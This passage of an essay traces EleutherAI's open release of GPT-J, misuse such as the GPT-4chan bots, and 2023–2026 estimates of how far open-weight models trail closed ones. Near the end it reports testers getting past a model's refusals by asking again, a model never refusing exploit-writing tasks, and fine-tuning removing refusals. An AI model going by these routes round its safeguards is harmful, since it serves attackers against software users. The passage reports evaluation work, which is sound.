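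Cottier's figures are mostly his own best guesses, and many of the ranges span a factor of ten. He warned that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field, and that many of his conclusions rested more on logic and intuition than on hard evidence. Image generation offered a contrast. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and by August anyone could download the weights of a rival, Stable Diffusion. When a reader raised this, Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion had taken about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, on more efficient chips. If compute was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, a model that needed less of it should spread faster.

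### Research with open models

EleutherAI's second argument was that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, need to see its calculations, and an API returns only text. EleutherAI also thought that the first AI system to transform society might be little more than a scaled-up version of existing models. If so, researchers should study those models while they were still harmless. That research had to include large models, because some abilities appear only in them.

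Researchers did use the models. Stella Biderman, who became EleutherAI's executive director, told a US Senate forum that hundreds had. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she linked to several examples, three of which show what kind of access researchers needed.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-Neo and GPT-J the beginnings of passages from the Pile and checked whether the models continued them word for word. The models did so more often if they were larger or if the passage appeared many times in the training data. The researchers concluded that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile. This matters for privacy because a model can repeat personal details it has memorised.

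In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues tested the models on arithmetic and counted how often each number appeared in the Pile. The models were far more accurate with common numbers than with rare ones, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points, so some of what looked like calculation was probably closer to recall.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues traced where a model stores a fact, such as the city a landmark stands in, and rewrote the fact by changing the weights of a single layer.

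Only the last of these strictly required the weights, and Meng's team did much of its work on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. GPT-J let them repeat the edits on a larger model. The other two studies depended on knowing exactly what was in the models' training data. In principle, a company could have supported both by publishing its training data and letting researchers query the model through an API. These examples make a stronger case for publishing data than for publishing weights, although the essay was about weights. Biderman stressed that anyone can check whether EleutherAI's models are repeating their training data or producing something new. She also said that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits, which is a reason not to rely on an API.

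Some people who shared EleutherAI's concern about AI safety thought it was working on the wrong thing. Connor Leahy had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, for money for the group. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's grantmakers, recalled in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 dialogue, that the fund rejected the application because EleutherAI "sure mostly seemed like capabilities-research", meaning work that makes AI more powerful rather than safer. He said the fund would have been glad to pay some of the same people to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

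Habryka's description was part of a wider complaint about Leahy, but it fits how the volunteers spent 2020 and 2021, when most of their effort went into data, training code and hardware. They did more safety research later, and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, then recommended a three-year, $2.6 million grant for EleutherAI's interpretability work. This suggests that the objection was to building models and not to the people doing it.

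### Misuse

EleutherAI's third argument was about what it called the "epistemic commons", a society's shared ability to work out what is true. It argued that language models were only the newest tool for attacking this ability, since troll farms were already cheap and social media algorithms already spread falsehoods widely. EleutherAI described keeping a model behind a commercial API as close to "security theatre", because it cost a company almost nothing and did nothing about those problems. It compared language models to Photoshop, which people had learned to live with instead of banning.

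The best-known misuse of an EleutherAI model came in June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three years of posts from /pol/, a 4chan message board notorious for racism. He called the result GPT-4chan and had bots post its output on the same board without telling the users. By his account, they posted about 15,000 messages in a day. He also put the weights on Hugging Face, which soon blocked access to them, but other people already had copies. Hundreds of researchers signed a public statement condemning what he had done.

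Kilcher showed that one person could make GPT-J produce hate speech and use it on people who had not agreed to take part. OpenAI could have refused to fine-tune a model on those posts, or closed his account once the bots started, but EleutherAI could do neither. Still, the episode is poor evidence of wider harm. The board was already full of such messages, and its users soon became suspicious, partly because so many posts carried the flag of the Seychelles. Kilcher then explained what he had done in a video. Someone running a covert propaganda campaign would not have done that, so a shortage of known cases is weak evidence that quiet misuse was rare.

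A less dramatic example bears more directly on OpenAI's controls. After AI Dungeon added its filter in April 2021, some players wanted a replacement. That summer a start-up called Anlatan launched NovelAI, a story-writing service that ran on fine-tuned versions of GPT-Neo and then GPT-J, and advertised that it would not censor what people wrote. Whether this counts as misuse depends on the story, but a rule that OpenAI had imposed on its customers lost some of its force within months because a small open model was good enough for writing stories. Robin, Shevlane's second interviewee at OpenAI, had feared this outcome.

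EleutherAI was right that delay would not solve the problem of machine-written propaganda, but delay could still have been useful. Tamkin and colleagues report that participants in the 2020 workshop also expected others to catch up, and wanted to use the time before then to agree on norms for releasing and using language models. The participants disagreed about how bad automated disinformation would be. Some thought it would be much cheaper than paying people to write disinformation, while others thought human labour might still be more cost-effective. Neither GPT-4chan nor NovelAI showed which group was right.

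### Behind the frontier

Jack Clark, who asked in his June 2021 newsletter why Google was helping, also described the release there as typical of a "multi-polar AI world", in which more and more groups would develop AI and each would choose how to release it. He did not agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments, but he was glad that it had made them in public and hoped that whoever at Google was donating the compute would do the same.

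Google, which had some of the largest private models in the world, paid for GPT-J's training run and could have declined. The volunteers needed this help from a leading AI company to match one of OpenAI's smaller models, which weakens the argument of advocates who cite them as proof that nobody can contain AI capabilities.

When critics said EleutherAI was speeding up the race to build powerful AI, its members replied that their models were too far behind the frontier to make much difference. The reply is convincing, because when EleutherAI released GPT-J, DeepMind had already had Gopher for about six months and had used nearly 40 times as much compute to train it. But if GPT-J was safe to release because it was so far behind, it is not evidence that outsiders could keep up. Leahy later added that the group had delayed or withheld some of its discoveries because they might be dangerous. Since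 EleutherAI had also promised not to publish anything unprecedented, its releases do not show what would happen if outsiders reached the frontier and wanted to publish.

OPT-175B is better evidence than GPT-J that others will match a closed model, even though it came nearly twice as long after GPT-3. Meta had its own chips and engineers, so it did not depend on donated computing power. It objected that restricted access was keeping researchers from studying the flaws of large models, and OpenAI had no way to stop Meta from releasing its own.

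## Whether later closed models were matched as fast, and what the debate made of it, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or training compute. Open models still matched it sooner than they had matched the full GPT-3, which took 23 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. An earlier Epoch report, led by Ben Cottier, who had studied how GPT-3 spread, picked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B instead. That model took about 16 months, as Time reported in November 2024.

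OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and open-weight models matched it about eight months later. In April 2026, two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, published the weights of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). There are only three cases, and the steps from one GPT to the next may not have been equally large, but each model was matched much sooner after its release than the one before.

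### How far behind open models are

The 23 months for GPT-3 measure how long one model went unmatched, but most recent estimates measure something else. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the age of the newest closed model that the best open one can equal. This gives a smaller number whenever an open model surpasses an older closed model. GPT-4, for example, went unmatched for 16 months, but Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind. Both figures can be right because Llama had by then overtaken GPT-4 and equalled closed models released in May 2024.

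Several groups now publish such estimates. Epoch combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Raschka uses a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) relies on data from METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch did the same for Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI returned to the subject in July with its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company.

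| Published | Source | Basis | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI, in Time | Best open and closed models | About a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Index, average for 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, public and private tests | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
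| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

Part of the spread comes from how the analysts treat near-ties. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the trials. This test is lenient, because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch required the open model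 to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The choice of tests matters more. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving the same task.

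On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched American models that were only two months old. It did come close to GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Epoch also acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Estimates of the lag based on public benchmarks are therefore probably too low.

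Raschka's figure is low in large part because it measures the lag on the day an open model was released, when the lag is shortest. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model equalled a closed model from 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown by 29 days.

It is hard to say whether the gap is still narrowing. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the long attack, though AISI considered the network attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Barry's later figure for the next version,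 GLM-5.3, shows no further narrowing. Epoch's overall average gap rose slightly between its two reports. In early 2026 the newsletter Interconnects, whose author is a prominent advocate of open models, described a gap of about six months as "holding steady".

Scores may also overstate how useful open models are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that companies pay Anthropic for. Users of OPT-175B had made a similar complaint about the claim that it matched GPT-3.

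All of these comparisons leave out unreleased closed models. Leading labs still hold models back, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so the true lead is longer than the public one by an amount outsiders can't measure.

### How followers catch up now

EleutherAI's GPT-J and Meta's OPT-175B each took more compute to train than the model they matched, about 40 per cent more in OPT-175B's case, on Epoch AI's figures. Recent followers have needed much less compute relative to the models they match. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 400 times the compute for GPT-J but only about a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 score within two points of each other on Epoch's index.

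Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close. These companies can invent better methods, but so can the leaders, who have more compute for experiments and pay higher salaries. Followers can also copy methods. After OpenAI showed with o1 that a model could learn to reason at length before answering, several developers did the same within months, sometimes with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although one of Shevlane's interviewees at OpenAI had named AlphaFold as the kind of system whose algorithms would protect it from being copied. But leaders can copy followers too, and a follower still has to run its own training while the leader keeps advancing.

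The third method, distillation, helps followers more than leaders. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling Claude. The gains were uneven on a set of hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not the full tenfold.

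This changes what an API protects, because the answers a company sells are now good training data for its competitors. A lab can stop this by cutting off customers it suspects or by withholding its best model, but both reduce its sales.

Followers also need chips, and they no longer depend on favours to get them. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI. American export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, so Chinese companies have rented them in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and the American labs'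 measures against distillation as a joint attack on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. By a rough calculation, going to 12 months could raise the average lag behind the frontier from five months to eight. If a model is d months behind on release and its successor comes T months later, the average lag is d + T/2, and here d is two months, as for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This assumes that no other open developer fills the gap and that Moonshot's models still arrive as close to the frontier as before, which is optimistic with less compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives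 a similar figure of up to nine months.

So the lag depends partly on policy, though nobody will know for some months how well the new rule works.

### Cottier's forecasts

In late 2022 Cottier gave a 70 per cent chance that the leading labs would become more closed, and they did. The GPT-3 paper listed model sizes and training settings, but Epoch's database has no compute figure for most of the leading closed models released since 2025. Meta changed course most visibly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, but in April 2026 Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, without the weights and said only that open versions might come eventually. OpenAI published an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, but two days later it released the much stronger GPT-5 without the weights.

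Cottier also expected a reactive push for openness to last at least five years. That forecast runs until late 2027 and looks likely to come true, although the push has come from an unexpected source. Meta's Llama models led it until DeepSeek published R1, after which several Chinese companies began to release their weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it changed its mind. In December 2026 the leading American open model was Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind Kimi by Raschka's measure. Much of this looks more like commercial rivalry than a protest against secrecy, and companies that opened their models for business reasons could switch to closed ones if their interests change.

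### What people conclude from the lag

EleutherAI argued in 2021 that restriction was futile and that defenders would do better with open models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes a similar case in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and he says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can. Delangue's example shows that open models are useful to a company full of AI engineers, but it does not show that a hospital could adapt as quickly as its attackers.

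Others accept that capabilities will spread but think a delay of months is valuable. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argued that the cost of matching a dangerous capability starts to fall once a leading lab reaches it, and that society should build defences before the capability becomes cheap. Pilz, Heim and Brown had explained why such an interval should exist in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford a given level of performance, but the richest developers also get more from their larger budgets, so they will usually discover new dangers first. On this view, a leader's caution can be worthwhile even if others later match its model.

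AISI applies the idea to hacking and treats its four to seven months as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, which they already have. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast they can act. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 Epoch researchers showed GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Months of warning help against such attacks only if software makers use the time to deliver updates faster.

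A third group stresses that nobody can undo a release. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that for some future models the risks of publishing the weights may outweigh the benefits, and that developers could get many of those benefits through alternatives such as staged release and controlled access for researchers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues answered such arguments in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed judging open models by marginal risk, the harm they make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other tools, and found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. EleutherAI had made a looser version of this point in 2021, and Stella Biderman co-authored the 2024 paper.

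The 2026 tests suggest that open models now pose a higher marginal risk than GPT-J did, at least for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved writing software exploits. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past its refusals by asking again. Even reliable refusals give little protection once a model's weights are public, because people can train the model to stop refusing. These tests don't measure how many real attacks open models have made possible, which is what Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to measure.

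By this time the usual examples in the debate were Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi. Cottier and Shevlane discuss EleutherAI at length, but they wrote when it was one of the few developers publishing large models.

### Withholding in 2026

Staged release returned in August 2026, when Z.ai, a company known for open weights, at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 on one test of finding known security flaws. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights while it finished safety work. By mid-October Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking, so the delay was far shorter than the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full.

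Closed developers have gone further and withheld even the use of a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query, so the pause may slow followers in a way that OpenAI's API never did. It will also make published estimates of the lag less informative, since they count only models the public can use.

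### Where EleutherAI's members went

EleutherAI now works on making open weights safer to publish. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including Biderman, removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. A model taught to refuse still has the knowledge, but the filtered models had never learned it. They still lacked most of it after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method also suits some dangers better than others, because developers can leave out papers on pathogens more easily than they can separate hacking from ordinary programming.

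Biderman has continued to defend open models, and in her statement to the US Senate forum she presented EleutherAI's models as a public good for research. But Connor Leahy, who once planned an open copy of what was then the largest model in the world, now campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, whether or not they would publish it.
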